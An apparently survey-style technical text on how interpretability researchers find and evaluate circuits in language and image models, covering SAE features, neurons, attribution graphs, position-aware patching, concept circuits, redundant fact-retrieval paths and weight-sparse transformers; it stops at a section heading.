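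In the earlier example, the activities of two neurons both rise by 0.7 when a text mentions a dog. An SAE could learn the direction (0.7, 0.7) as one feature and represent the mention with a single activation of 1. A circuit then needs one feature node instead of two neurons. Since the SAE's dictionary can hold more features than the vector has dimensions, it can also describe concepts in superposition.

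Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M. Each dictionary had 32,768 features, 64 times the number of dimensions in the residual stream. The reconstruction errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activity. Even a small error can matter a lot to a behaviour, because the logit difference may depend on a direction that varies little. Marks and colleagues therefore kept each error in the graph as a separate node. The features and the error add up exactly to the original activity, so the model's output stays the same until a researcher ablates something.

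### Features and neurons in Pythia-70M

They tested subject-verb agreement in four sentence structures, such as "The athlete that the managers like", which should continue with "does". They estimated each node's effect with averaged gradients, much as EAP-IG does for edges, then kept the nodes whose effect exceeded a threshold and set the others to their average values. Fewer than 100 feature nodes recovered most of the model's performance, whereas recovering half took about 1,500 neurons. The neuron circuit therefore had at least 15 times as many nodes. Because there are 64 times as many candidate features as neurons, it also took up nearly 1,000 times as large a share of its graph.

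Feature circuits also did better than neuron circuits on completeness. Ablating a few feature nodes removed the model's ability to do the task, even with every error node left in place, whereas the same effect required ablating hundreds of neurons.

Error nodes make size comparisons less clear. Each error node is a 512-dimensional vector that a circuit keeps or drops as a single node. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison with neuron circuits unfair, so they also measured feature circuits without error nodes. Removing the MLP and attention errors did limited harm, but removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model and lowered the best performance that any circuit could reach. Some of the behaviour therefore depended on information that the SAEs did not capture.

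The scores also exclude the first two of the model's six layers, which stayed intact in every test. Features in those layers mostly detect particular words, and the test sentences contained words that were not in the sentences used to find the circuit. If the layers had not been left intact, a circuit could have failed just because it lacked a detector for a new word. Leaving them intact is reasonable for a study of grammar, but it means the 100 nodes are only part of what the model needs to predict the verb from the input.

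Marks and colleagues had other evidence that features are useful units. Crowdworkers rated them significantly more interpretable than neurons. The researchers also trained a classifier to predict people's professions from data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. A person then inspected the classifier's features and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on balanced data rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, so removing gender features left much of the information about professions intact.

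### Which neurons to count

In that study, a "neuron" was one coordinate of a component's output vector. Arora and colleagues argue that this is the wrong unit for an MLP. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately. A matrix called the down projection then combines the results into the output vector, whose axes are largely arbitrary.

Suppose one hidden unit in Llama 3.1 8B encodes whether the subject is plural and writes equally strongly to all 4,096 output coordinates. A circuit of hidden units needs one node to capture this signal, while a circuit of output coordinates needs 2,048 nodes to recover half of it.

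Arora and colleagues used the same four sentence structures to compare the two kinds of neuron in Llama 3.1 8B. They found circuits from 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 other pairs. Circuits of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. The hidden-unit circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features, but this comparison used integrated gradients, which can be noisy in deep models.

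Arora and colleagues removed the remaining gap with RelP, a different attribution method. RelP calculates gradients while holding the model's normalisation denominators, attention patterns and MLP gating factors constant at their values for the current prompt. It also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two signals. In a product such as 3 × 4 = 12, each factor would otherwise get credit for 12, or 24 in total, but halving gives each factor 6. RelP needs one backward pass, while their version of integrated gradients needs ten. These simplifications affect only the attribution scores, because they tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

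With RelP, about 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. These circuits were about as small as those made of SAE features.

Marks and colleagues' comparison is therefore not evidence against neurons in general. The gap between hidden units and output coordinates appeared within one model, so a difference between models can't explain it. But the 200 neurons can't be compared directly with the 1,500 in Pythia-70M. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated MLPs, which Llama has and Pythia lacks, may encourage sparse activity. Their neuron circuits also exclude the attention heads, which all kept running. In a sentence like the one about the athlete, only attention can carry the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb. The count of 200 omits that step, just as the IOI circuit's count of 26 heads omits the MLPs.

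The circuits look much less sparse when we count edges. Arora and colleagues ranked the edges between the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and needed about 100,000 of them to exceed 80% faithfulness. They concede that even when counted in neurons, a reasonably complete circuit is too large for a person to interpret easily.

They also traced how the instruction-tuned version of the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. From 257 neurons with high scores, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing the "state" group did not alter the top answer. Changing one neuron in the "say a capital" group switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions, so single neurons can have large and specific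 effects. The tidy grouping is weaker evidence because the researchers chose the 23 neurons partly for their clear descriptions.

### Attribution graphs

A transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts its output through a layer of sparse features, so it describes the MLP's computation, whereas an SAE describes only a component's activity. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses cross-layer transcoders, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If several MLPs in a row amplify the same concept, one feature can represent it across all of them, which shortens the explanation.

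Replacing all of a model's MLPs with transcoder features gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer language model, the largest replacement had 10 million features and chose the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. To exclude easy prompts, the test used only those that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence. Still, explaining the replacement would often mean explaining an answer that the original didn't give.

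Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They add error nodes that supply the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction, and they freeze the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values in the original model. The local replacement model then matches the original's output exactly on that prompt.

This match doesn't measure the quality of the transcoder. A transcoder that always predicted zero would also give a perfect match, because the error nodes would supply the entire output of every MLP. The important tests are how much of the computation passes through features instead of errors, and whether the replacement responds to changes as the original does.

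Freezing makes the direct effects between features linear. The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

where a(s) is the activity of s and w(s → t) is the strength of the connection. If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 3 and a connection of 0.5 to "say Austin", and a "capital" feature has an activity of 2 and a connection of 0.6, the two edges contribute 1.5 and 1.2. If there are no other inputs, "say Austin" receives 2.7 and becomes active if that is above its threshold. The resulting network of features, input tokens, errors and output logits is an attribution graph. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that these effects are exact, but only given the frozen attention patterns and denominators.

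Freezing the attention patterns would hide how the S-Inhibition Heads turn attention away from John in the IOI circuit, because the Name Mover Heads would attend to Mary whatever the S-Inhibition Heads output. An attribution graph could show the model copying Mary's name but not why it copies her name rather than John's.

Attribution graphs are also dense before pruning. About a hundred features are active at each token position, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph by keeping the nodes and edges with the most direct or indirect influence on the output. Their default settings remove about 90% of the nodes and reduce the explained behaviour by 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

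Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, who replicated the method across five organisations, found that for a given sparsity, graphs were worse with too much pruning or none at all. They recommend training transcoders with 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the rest. At the sparsity levels they cared about, cross-layer transcoders outperformed separate transcoders for each layer, even with the same number of parameters.

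Ameisen and colleagues check a graph against the original model by changing the model's activity along one feature's direction and comparing the effects on other features and the output with the graph's predictions. They call agreement in this test mechanistic faithfulness. The effects generally matched the predictions qualitatively, with some deviations.

Hanna and Ameisen ran similar tests on Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the largest model continues with "an", and its graph contains features for "accountant" that promote this article. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely in sentences that called for it. On sentences where the models had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the features by five made "an" more likely, while multiplying random features did not. Neither change had much effect when the right article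 was "a". The tested features therefore affect the original model's choice of article, but testing selected features can't show how much the graphs leave out.

An attribution graph may also predict the right answer while misdescribing the algorithm. Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, but attribution graphs of addition show features for particular combinations of inputs, like entries in a lookup table. Transcoders are trained to preserve information but not geometry, so they can split one continuous structure into many separate features. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so it can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but not directly how it adds in general.

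Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a researcher can't trace the signals they carry further back. Lindsey and colleagues report that in many cases, errors kept them from tracing the important circuits. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) also says that attribution graphs only partially reveal a model's steps.

### Circuits small enough to read

If a person has to interpret every feature, a circuit can't contain many of them. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) tested budgets from 50 to 800 feature occurrences per prompt, where an occurrence is one feature at one token position. The tests used cross-layer transcoders for Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B on the IOI and Docstring tasks. The paper's basic method, feature attribution patching (FAP), makes the same kind of estimate as EAP at each place where a feature writes, then sums the estimates.

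In one comparison, 100 occurrences chosen by FAP matched the KL divergence of about 4,000 chosen at random from the features active on the prompt. This 40-fold gap shows that most active features contribute little to the task. Because the baseline was random selection, the gap doesn't mean that FAP's circuits are 40 times smaller than those of other methods.

A second method, FAP-Synergy, reconsiders features that narrowly miss the cut-off. For two features b and c, it calculates

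synergy(b, c) = M(b and c) − M(b) − M(c)

where M is the performance that the features recover. If b and c are the inputs to an AND gate, neither recovers anything alone, and the synergy is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. For an ADDER gate it is 0, and for an OR gate it is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. FAP-Synergy raises a feature's score when its typical synergy with features already in the circuit is positive and ignores negative values, so it can rescue the inputs to AND gates.

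The table gives the KL divergence from the full model on IOI; lower is better. CLT-RelP is a version of RelP for transcoder features. Chen and colleagues used the 75-occurrence budget only for an extra test of the two baselines.

| Model and method | 50 occurrences | 75 occurrences | 200 occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, FAP-Synergy | 1.22 | Not tested | 0.85 |
| Llama, FAP | 1.33 | 1.22 | 0.85 |
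| Llama, CLT-RelP | 1.32 | 1.23 | 0.87 |
| Llama, patching single features | 1.26 | Not tested | 1.22 |
| Gemma, FAP-Synergy | 0.82 | Not tested | 0.52 |
| Gemma, FAP | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Gemma, CLT-RelP | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Gemma, patching single features | 0.81 | Not tested | 0.76 |

With 50 occurrences, FAP-Synergy did about as well as the two baselines did with 75. Chen and colleagues conclude that it cuts the work of interpreting the circuit by a third. The reduction could differ, because the limit on occurrences applies to each prompt separately, while the work depends on the number of distinct features across all prompts. Simply patching one feature at a time also did as well on Gemma with 50 occurrences.

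That simpler method then almost stopped improving. On average, only 185 features in Gemma and 255 in Llama had any measurable effect when patched alone, so the method could not rank the others. Chen and colleagues attribute this to redundancy between features, which is also why noising misses the inputs to an OR gate.

They report that FAP, FAP-Synergy and CLT-RelP converge from about 400 occurrences, but on both tasks and both models their KL divergences were already within 0.02 of each other at 200. The choice among these three methods therefore matters mainly for very small circuits.

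Agreement between the methods doesn't mean that their circuits are faithful. On IOI, FAP-Synergy's faithfulness was 0.30 for Llama and 0.34 for Gemma with 50 occurrences, and 0.43 and 0.55 with 200. The 50-occurrence circuits, which are small enough for a person to read in full, recovered only about a third of the models' preference for the right name. Features also became harder to describe as the number of occurrences grew. One score measures whether a feature's description is clear enough for someone to write text that activates the feature. On Docstring in Llama, this score fell from 0.77 with 50 occurrences to 0.64 with 100.

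### Faithfulness scores of 3.48 and 0.07

Small feature circuits can also produce scores far above 1. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied garden path sentences, which at first suggest the wrong grammatical structure. For example, "After the politician signed the bill" can continue with a comma if the politician signed the bill, or with "was" if "the bill" begins a new clause. Similarly, "The guitarist knew the song" can end with a full stop if the song is what the guitarist knew, or continue with "was", as in "The guitarist knew the song was too long".

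They built circuits from Marks and colleagues' SAE features for Pythia-70M and from publicly available features for Gemma-2-2B:

| Model | Sentences like the politician's | Sentences like the guitarist's |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 3.48 (65 features) | 0.20 (155 features) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.23 | 0.07 |

A score of 3.48 means the circuit moved the logit difference about three and a half times as far from the empty circuit's value as the full model did. Hanna and Mueller think the circuit lacks many features that promote the garden path reading and would normally offset the features it includes. When they lowered the threshold to add features, the score gradually but unevenly approached 1, which supports this explanation.

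The way they averaged the scores may also have contributed. They divided before averaging, so a sentence where the model's own effect is close to zero can get a very large score, as in the tests of the IOI circuit. With only 24 sentences of each type, a few such sentences could raise the average considerably.

The score of 0.07 means that the Gemma circuit recovered almost none of the model's behaviour, even though Hanna and Mueller left every feature in the first three layers running. They estimate that a faithfulness close to 1 would require many hundreds of features in Pythia and over 1,000 in Gemma, too many to label by hand.

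A circuit with low faithfulness is missing a lot, but the features it does contain can still matter. In Pythia, Hanna and Mueller found features that detect subjects, objects and the boundaries or verbs of clauses. Activating some of these and switching others off reversed the model's preferred reading for both types of sentence, including the type whose circuit had a faithfulness of 0.20. Intervening on the same number of random features did not. They repeated the test on almost 8,000 sentences of each type and got the same result.

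### Edges at particular positions

Circuit size also depends on whether the same edge at two token positions counts once or twice. Most automatic methods give an edge a single score for the whole prompt, then keep or remove it at every position. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can distort how edges are ranked. An edge that scores +5 at one position and −5 at another totals 0, so the search drops it. An edge that scores 1 at each of ten positions totals 10 and outranks an edge that scores 8 at the one position where it matters.

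They measured both effects on IOI in GPT-2 small. Preventing scores from cancelling across positions changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges. Ranking edges by their largest score at any position, instead of by the sum of absolute scores, changed 17.5%. Varying only the sample of prompts changed less than 4% of the top edges.

Position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP) scores every edge separately at each position. It also scores the connections through which an attention head takes information from one position to another. On Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, the position-aware circuits were about as faithful as ordinary ones, with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Circuits for IOI, and for a test of gender bias in Llama-3-8B, also reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes. These comparisons measured faithfulness as the share of prompts on which the circuit's top answer matched the model's.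 This is a lenient test because it ignores how strongly the circuit prefers that answer.

Some of the reduction in circuit size comes from removing unnecessary copies of edges. A Greater-Than prompt has about 12 tokens, so a circuit that ignores position must keep about 12 copies of an edge that may matter at only one position. Removing the other 11 makes the circuit more specific, but it doesn't reveal a simpler set of connections between heads and MLPs. Reductions much larger than 12-fold would have to come from elsewhere, such as better rankings or treating connections between positions separately.

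Positions are harder to compare when prompts differ in length. "War" and "Black Plague" can play the same role in a sentence, but one has more tokens than the other. Haklay and colleagues therefore divide each prompt into labelled spans, such as "subject", and treat each span as one position. They had a language model define the spans, with or without information about which tokens most affected the model under study. In the Greater-Than task, the language model put all four digits of the starting year into one span when it lacked this information, but separated the first two digits from the last two when it had it, as the human-designed version did. The version with one span for the year gave less faithful circuits at small sizes but more faithful ones at larger sizes.

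## Single concepts in image models and single facts in language models

The circuits described so far mostly explain a task, such as choosing between two names. Researchers also look for the circuit behind a single concept, such as "wheel" or "blue sky", or a single fact. For a task, a search can rank units by their effect on the output, but a concept often has no output of its own. An image classifier has a logit for "scoreboard" but none for the sky behind the scoreboard, so researchers need another way to decide which units carry the concept. If the network spreads the concept over many units, this decision can determine what the circuit looks like.

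### Growing a circuit from one neuron

Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, start from single neurons in image classifiers. In a convolutional network, their "neuron" is a channel, which applies one detector at every position in the image. They look for neurons that respond to a given image more strongly than to about 99% of the images in a dataset. Each of these neurons is the root of a circuit that they grow forward, layer by layer.

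Two scores determine which neurons in the next layer join. The neuron sensitivity score measures how much each of them depends on the current neuron:

S(c → i) = max(0, a(i) − a′(i)) / Σ max(0, a(j) − a′(j)), summed over the neurons j in the next layer

where a(i) is the normal activity of neuron i and a′(i) is its activity when neuron c is set to zero. Suppose that switching off c lowers three neurons by 4, 1 and 0 and raises a fourth by 2. Their scores are 0.8, 0.2, 0 and 0.

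The semantic flow score measures whether two neurons respond to similar things. Kwon and colleagues list the images that activate each neuron most strongly and calculate what share of the first neuron's list also appears in the second's. If two lists of ten have four images in common, the score is 0.4. This filters out neurons that depend on c but respond to something unrelated.

A neuron joins the circuit if its sensitivity score is unusually high for the layer and its semantic flow score is above the layer's average. Each new neuron becomes a starting point, and the circuit grows until no more neurons qualify.

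One image can strongly activate many neurons, so it can yield many circuits. In ResNet50, a standard image classifier, a photograph of a scoreboard yielded 17 circuits, including ones for the sky, flags and a clock, and a photograph of a window screen yielded 11. Relaxing the requirement for roots from the top 1% to the top 10% produces more circuits, so these numbers are not counts of the concepts the network detects in each image.

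Starting from single neurons is awkward for distributed concepts. In the earlier example of a concept spread over 100 units, the concept may get no circuit because no unit responds strongly enough to become a root, or it may get ten circuits because ten units do. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that one concept may be spread across several circuits, especially when the thresholds are strict.

Like other noising tests, the sensitivity score misses both inputs of an OR gate. It also leaves out every connection through which one neuron suppresses another, although Liu and colleagues found strong negative paths in their digit classifier.

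A circuit's concept can also change gradually across layers, because the semantic flow score compares only neighbouring layers. If each neuron shares half its top images with the next, the first and third may share none. In one circuit for a peacock, the neurons progress from broad blue tones to blue patterns on decorative objects. That could be one concept becoming more specific or turning into another.

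### Removing the circuits from 100 images

Kwon and colleagues tested their circuits on 100 ImageNet photographs by setting the circuits' neurons to zero. For comparison, they also zeroed the same number of random neurons and the same number of neurons outside the circuits. The table shows the average logit.

| Neurons set to zero | ResNet50 | ResNet101 | VGG19 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
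| None | 17.17 | 17.46 | 20.94 | 17.34 |
| In the circuits | 6.41 | 6.18 | 12.93 | 12.95 |
| Random | 15.66 | 13.80 | 19.03 | 15.01 |
| Outside the circuits | 16.12 | 14.58 | 19.93 | 15.88 |

Removing the circuits' neurons lowered the logit by an average of 8.6 across the four networks, compared with 2.4 for random neurons and 1.6 for neurons outside the circuits. (The paper gives 1.74 for the last figure, which doesn't match its table.) In three vision transformers, removing the circuits lowered average accuracy from 73.6% to 39.7%, while removing random neurons lowered it to 72.8%.

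Kwon and colleagues conclude that the circuits are faithful and complete, but they define both words unusually. They call a circuit faithful if removing it does a lot of damage, and complete if removing equally many other neurons does little. They did not run a network with only the circuits switched on, so the results don't show that the circuits are sufficient.

The comparison with random neurons is also lenient. The search tends to select neurons that are active on the image, whereas many random neurons may be nearly silent, so setting them to zero would change little. The test also does not establish how large the circuits should be, because the damage stayed largely the same when Kwon and colleagues loosened the sensitivity threshold, which adds neurons.

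In a second test, Kwon and colleagues ranked the edges in the last block of ResNet50 and then removed or restored them in order. Performance fell slightly faster, and recovered slightly faster, when the edges were ranked by an earlier gradient method that builds a single circuit. That method was therefore somewhat better at identifying the edges that matter most for classification. Kwon and colleagues point out that their method separates the edges by concept and caused a larger overall drop. A researcher who only wants to explain the predicted class gains little from that separation.

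### Neurons or directions

The gradient method, cross-layer attribution, comes from *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024). A researcher specifies a concept with example images, and the method scores each pair of neurons in neighbouring layers by multiplying the first neuron's activity by its gradient effect on the second. It selects k neurons in every layer, then sweeps backwards and forwards through the layers, reselecting in each one the k neurons with the strongest links to those chosen in the neighbouring layer, until the selection stops changing.

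Olah and colleagues had earlier traced a car circuit by hand in InceptionV1, another image classifier. One neuron detected cars, and three neurons in the layer before it detected wheels, windows and car bodies. With k = 5 and 100 photographs of cars, cross-layer attribution found all four, along with other car detectors. But the researcher chooses k, so the method returns five neurons per layer whether the network uses two or two hundred, and the result is not evidence that the circuit is sparse.

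Rajaram and colleagues also devised a test that isolates the concept better than measuring the drop in one logit. They made composite images, each combining two objects, and retrained InceptionV1 to name the pair, such as "sports car and loafer". They then cut the connections between the first two layers of the sports-car circuit and showed the network pictures of a sports car with a loafer. The network spread its predictions roughly evenly over all the classes that included a loafer. It could still recognise the loafer but no longer the sports car, as we would expect if the circuit carried that one concept.

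This test also included the control that Kwon and colleagues lacked, which was to remove the most active neurons in each layer. That did some damage, but removing the neurons selected by cross-layer attribution did much more. The two sets overlapped little, so many strongly active neurons evidently had little influence on the answer.

Cross-layer attribution can include several neurons for one concept, but each neuron brings along everything else it responds to. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, avoid this by using directions across a whole layer as their units. For a set of images from one class, they proceed as follows:

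1. Divide each image into regions that the network represents similarly, using its own activations.
2. In each layer, group similar regions from all the images. The centre of each group is a concept.
3. For a concept in an earlier layer, train a linear classifier to separate its regions from random images. This gives the concept a direction.
4. For a concept in a later layer, count how many of its regions move closer to the group's centre when the earlier layer's activity shifts slightly along that direction.

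The weight of the edge between the two concepts is the share of regions that move closer. A weight of 0.9 means the earlier concept supports the later one in 90% of the regions, however weak the support is.

In the earlier example of two neurons that both rise by 0.7 for a dog, this method could represent the dog as one node. But as Kwon and colleagues point out, such a node doesn't correspond to any particular part of the network, so it is hard to say where the concept is.

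Kowal and colleagues tested the directions on 50 ImageNet classes by suppressing one randomly chosen concept in each of four layers. Accuracy fell faster than when they suppressed random directions. They also measured how distributed a representation is by its branching factor, the number of links per concept. When they analysed every layer of three networks, the branching factor ranged from 5 to 15 before converging to about 2 near the output, where the remaining concepts were typically the object and its background. The exact values depend on how the clustering divides the regions, but they suggest that a concept in the middle of these networks usually has many links, most of which a single chain would leave out.

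### Edge circuits for one class

None of these methods tests whether a concept's circuit works alone. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) does test this, but for whole classes such as "zebra". Its method, Vi-CD, applies ACDC's greedy search to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches.

ACDC requires a comparison input that lacks the relevant information. For IOI, researchers can create one by changing a name, but an object such as a zebra covers many image patches. Żukowska and colleagues therefore use a segmentation program to cut the object out of the photograph and an inpainting model to fill the hole with plausible background. When the search removes an edge, it replaces the edge's value with the one from the inpainted photograph.

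To make the search computationally feasible, they give all the heads in a layer a shared input node. ViT-B, one of their two models, has the same layout of heads and MLPs as GPT-2 small, so the shared nodes reduce its graph from 11,611 edges to 2,041.

ViT-B kept near-perfect accuracy with the circuits that Vi-CD found, which used fewer than 10% of these edges, or about 200. These circuits were roughly ten times sparser than equally accurate ones from EAP-IG, while EAP did little better than random selection. This agrees with Khadka's comparison of ACDC and EAP-IG in GPT-2 small.

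The measure of faithfulness is weak, though, because Żukowska and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class. A zebra circuit that output "zebra" for every image would score 100%. They partly addressed this by merging the circuits of two classes. The merged circuit could tell images of the two classes apart without further training, which would not have been possible if each original circuit had given the same output for every image.

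The circuits also leave out the background by design. An inpainted photograph has the same background as the original, so the ablated edges still carry information about it. Kowal and colleagues found that roads and trees strongly influenced a network's recognition of tow trucks. A Vi-CD circuit for tow trucks would rely on signals like these without including the edges that carry them.

When Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search for one class with different photographs, the circuits typically overlapped by 0.6 to 0.8. They attribute the differences to redundancy in the model and suggest that a search produces a distribution of plausible circuits. But overlap rose steadily as they increased the number of photographs from 8 to 128, so small samples probably caused some of the variation too. Circuits for similar classes, such as two breeds of corgi, shared more edges than circuits for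 unrelated classes.

They also tested whether the concept in weapon circuits matters outside classification. In a benchmark that adds weapon words to captions, the model OpenCLIP wrongly matched harmless images to the altered captions 11.7% of the time. Suppressing weapon-related activity along the circuits' edges reduced this to about 5%. Suppressing it along the same number of random edges reduced it to about 9%, so roughly two fifths of the improvement didn't depend on choosing the right edges.

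### Circuits made of silent neurons

A circuit can pass a test of sufficiency and still consist of parts that the network wasn't using. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) gave an early warning of this in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*. They asked whether sparse pathways encode an image's critical features when researchers choose them with a pruning objective, that is, by finding a small set of neurons that preserves the network's response when all the others are set to zero.

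A network with two neurons shows how this can go wrong. Suppose E has an activity of 3 on some image, and

D = ReLU(2 − E),  output = E + 1.5D

In the intact network D is 0, so the output is 3. If we keep only E, the output is still 3. If we keep only D, E becomes 0, D rises to 2, and the output is again 3. Both one-neuron circuits are perfectly faithful, but D is active only after we remove E.

To show that this can happen in a real classifier, Khakzar and colleagues designed a greedy algorithm to spare silent neurons. They ran it on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs and kept 10% of the neurons. About 69% of the neurons it kept had been silent in the intact network. An existing method learns how strongly to keep each neuron. When it started with every neuron fully on, only about 8% of the neurons it selected had been silent. The 69% figure shows how badly the objective can fail, but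 the 8% figure is a better guide to ordinary use.

They instead select neurons by how much each contributes to the response in the intact network. The simplest version multiplies a neuron's activity by the slope of the output with respect to that activity. In the example, E scores 3 × 1 = 3 and D scores 0 × 1.5 = 0, so this version selects E. A second version uses integrated gradients. Both always give silent neurons a score of zero, so the selected pathways exclude them by definition.

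Better evidence comes from what the pathways respond to. Khakzar and colleagues restricted the network to 2% of its neurons and generated images that maximised its response. For a photograph of figs, the pathways chosen by contribution produced images of figs. The pathways chosen by pruning produced something like noise, except those from the method that started with every neuron on. The contribution-based pathways also did well at identifying the pixels that mattered for the prediction. But in that test, the researchers held all the other neurons at their original values, which automatically preserved the network's response. This supports using the pathways to identify important features, but doesn't show that they could produce the response alone.

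Whether D belongs in an explanation depends on the question being asked. Like the Backup Name Mover Heads in the IOI circuit, D helps explain how the network compensates for damage. It does not explain how the network responded to this image. The same ambiguity affects the search for circuits behind facts.

### Several paths to one fact

Given "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", a language model should continue with "German". In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) asked which layers must process the words "Angela Merkel" for this to happen. They studied Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers), using 2,000 prompts that each model answered correctly.

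Their search has two stages. The first finds the earliest layer after which the name needs no more processing. To test a layer, they copy the name's vectors from that layer into all later layers and check whether the model still answers "German".

The second stage looks for layers to skip before that point. It uses a prompt about another person, such as Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. Starting from the name's input vectors, the search jumps to the highest layer from which the model can still answer "German". The skipped layers take their values from the Bill Gates prompt. For example, if a jump to layer 5 fails but a jump to layer 4 works, layer 4 joins the path and the search continues from its output. The search repeats this until the name needs no more processing.

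Hochman and colleagues call the result a minimal path, meaning that removing any layer from it would lose the answer. The greedy search guarantees this only if skipping more layers never restores an answer that an earlier skip lost. Such restoration can happen in the XOR network described earlier.

To find an alternative path, they repeated the second stage but allowed the path to end at any layer. This gave a different path for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. The table shows averages, and each path's length includes the input vectors as one step.

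| | Llama, first path | Llama, alternative | Qwen, first path | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Final layer | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
| Layers skipped | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

The first paths are not very sparse within the range they cover. Only 33.1% of Llama's paths skipped any layer, compared with 78.6% of Qwen's, so "non-contiguous" describes Qwen's paths better. Each step is also a whole layer. An average path in Llama includes about five layers, which contain roughly 70,000 MLP neurons, and the search doesn't show how many of those neurons the fact requires.

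A path is not always a simple chain. Hochman and colleagues gave Llama's later layers only the final vectors of its first path and replaced everything before those vectors with values from the other prompt. The model then lost the answer 44.5% of the time. In those cases, the answer also depended on information from the name reaching other words in the prompt at earlier steps.

They then joined the beginning of one path to the end of the other. At least one such hybrid worked for 35.4% of the prompts in Llama and 32.8% in Qwen. This result and the limits of a greedy search suggest that two paths per fact is an underestimate.

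The location of the alternative paths depends on the replacement values. When the skipped layers received the path's own most recent vectors instead of values from another prompt, the paths' average final layer rose from 13.93 to 17.73 in Llama and from 18.06 to 20.87 in Qwen, but their lengths changed little. Hochman and colleagues also say it is unclear whether the models use these deeper layers to retrieve facts in normal operation. Like neuron D, an alternative path may work only because of the intervention.

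An account that names one path can still be correct that the path is sufficient, but it is wrong if it describes every layer on that path as necessary to the model. When an alternative path skips one of those layers, the layer processes Bill Gates instead of Angela Merkel and the model still answers "German", so the answer doesn't require that layer even though the first path does.

Hase and colleagues reported in 2023 that the best places to edit a fact often differ from the places where localisation methods find it. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit succeeds by changing a necessary step in the computation, wherever the knowledge is stored, but they did not test this by editing the models. If the alternative paths also operate without intervention, disabling only the path identified in an explanation to erase a fact could leave it retrievable through another.

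## Networks trained to be sparse

The searches described so far work on networks that were not trained to keep mechanisms small or separate. Some researchers change the network instead, hoping that small circuits will then describe its computation more accurately. They have forced most of its connections to zero, cut most of the links between token positions, or let only a few neurons be active at a time.

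### Holding most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained GPT-2-style transformers on Python code while holding most of their weights at zero. After each training step, they kept the weights with the largest magnitudes in each matrix and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight could become nonzero again if its next update was large enough. The share of nonzero weights fell gradually over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

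In an ordinary transformer, every neuron can read every dimension of the residual stream, so the network can spread a concept over many dimensions without penalty. If each neuron has only a few connections, it can't read a concept that is spread over hundreds of dimensions. According to a forum post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, weight sparsity also helps because weights of exactly zero can't carry interference, the small unwanted effects that overlapping concepts have on one another.

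Each node in these circuits is a single neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one read from or write to a single dimension of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they learned a mask over the nodes, much as Edge Pruning does over edges, and mean-ablated the excluded nodes, replacing their activations with averages over the training data. The usual target was a cross-entropy loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

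Circuits in a sparse model had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with a similar loss on the training data. Ablating the circuits' nodes while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The 16-fold reduction is in the number of edges, and in a dense model every possible connection between two kept nodes is an edge. If 20 nodes each feed the same 20 others, the circuit has 400 edges. A sparse circuit with the same 40 nodes but 25 edges would be 16 times smaller by this measure. A person can trace 25 edges far more easily than 400, but we can't infer from the reduction whether fewer nodes take part.

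### Closing a quotation mark

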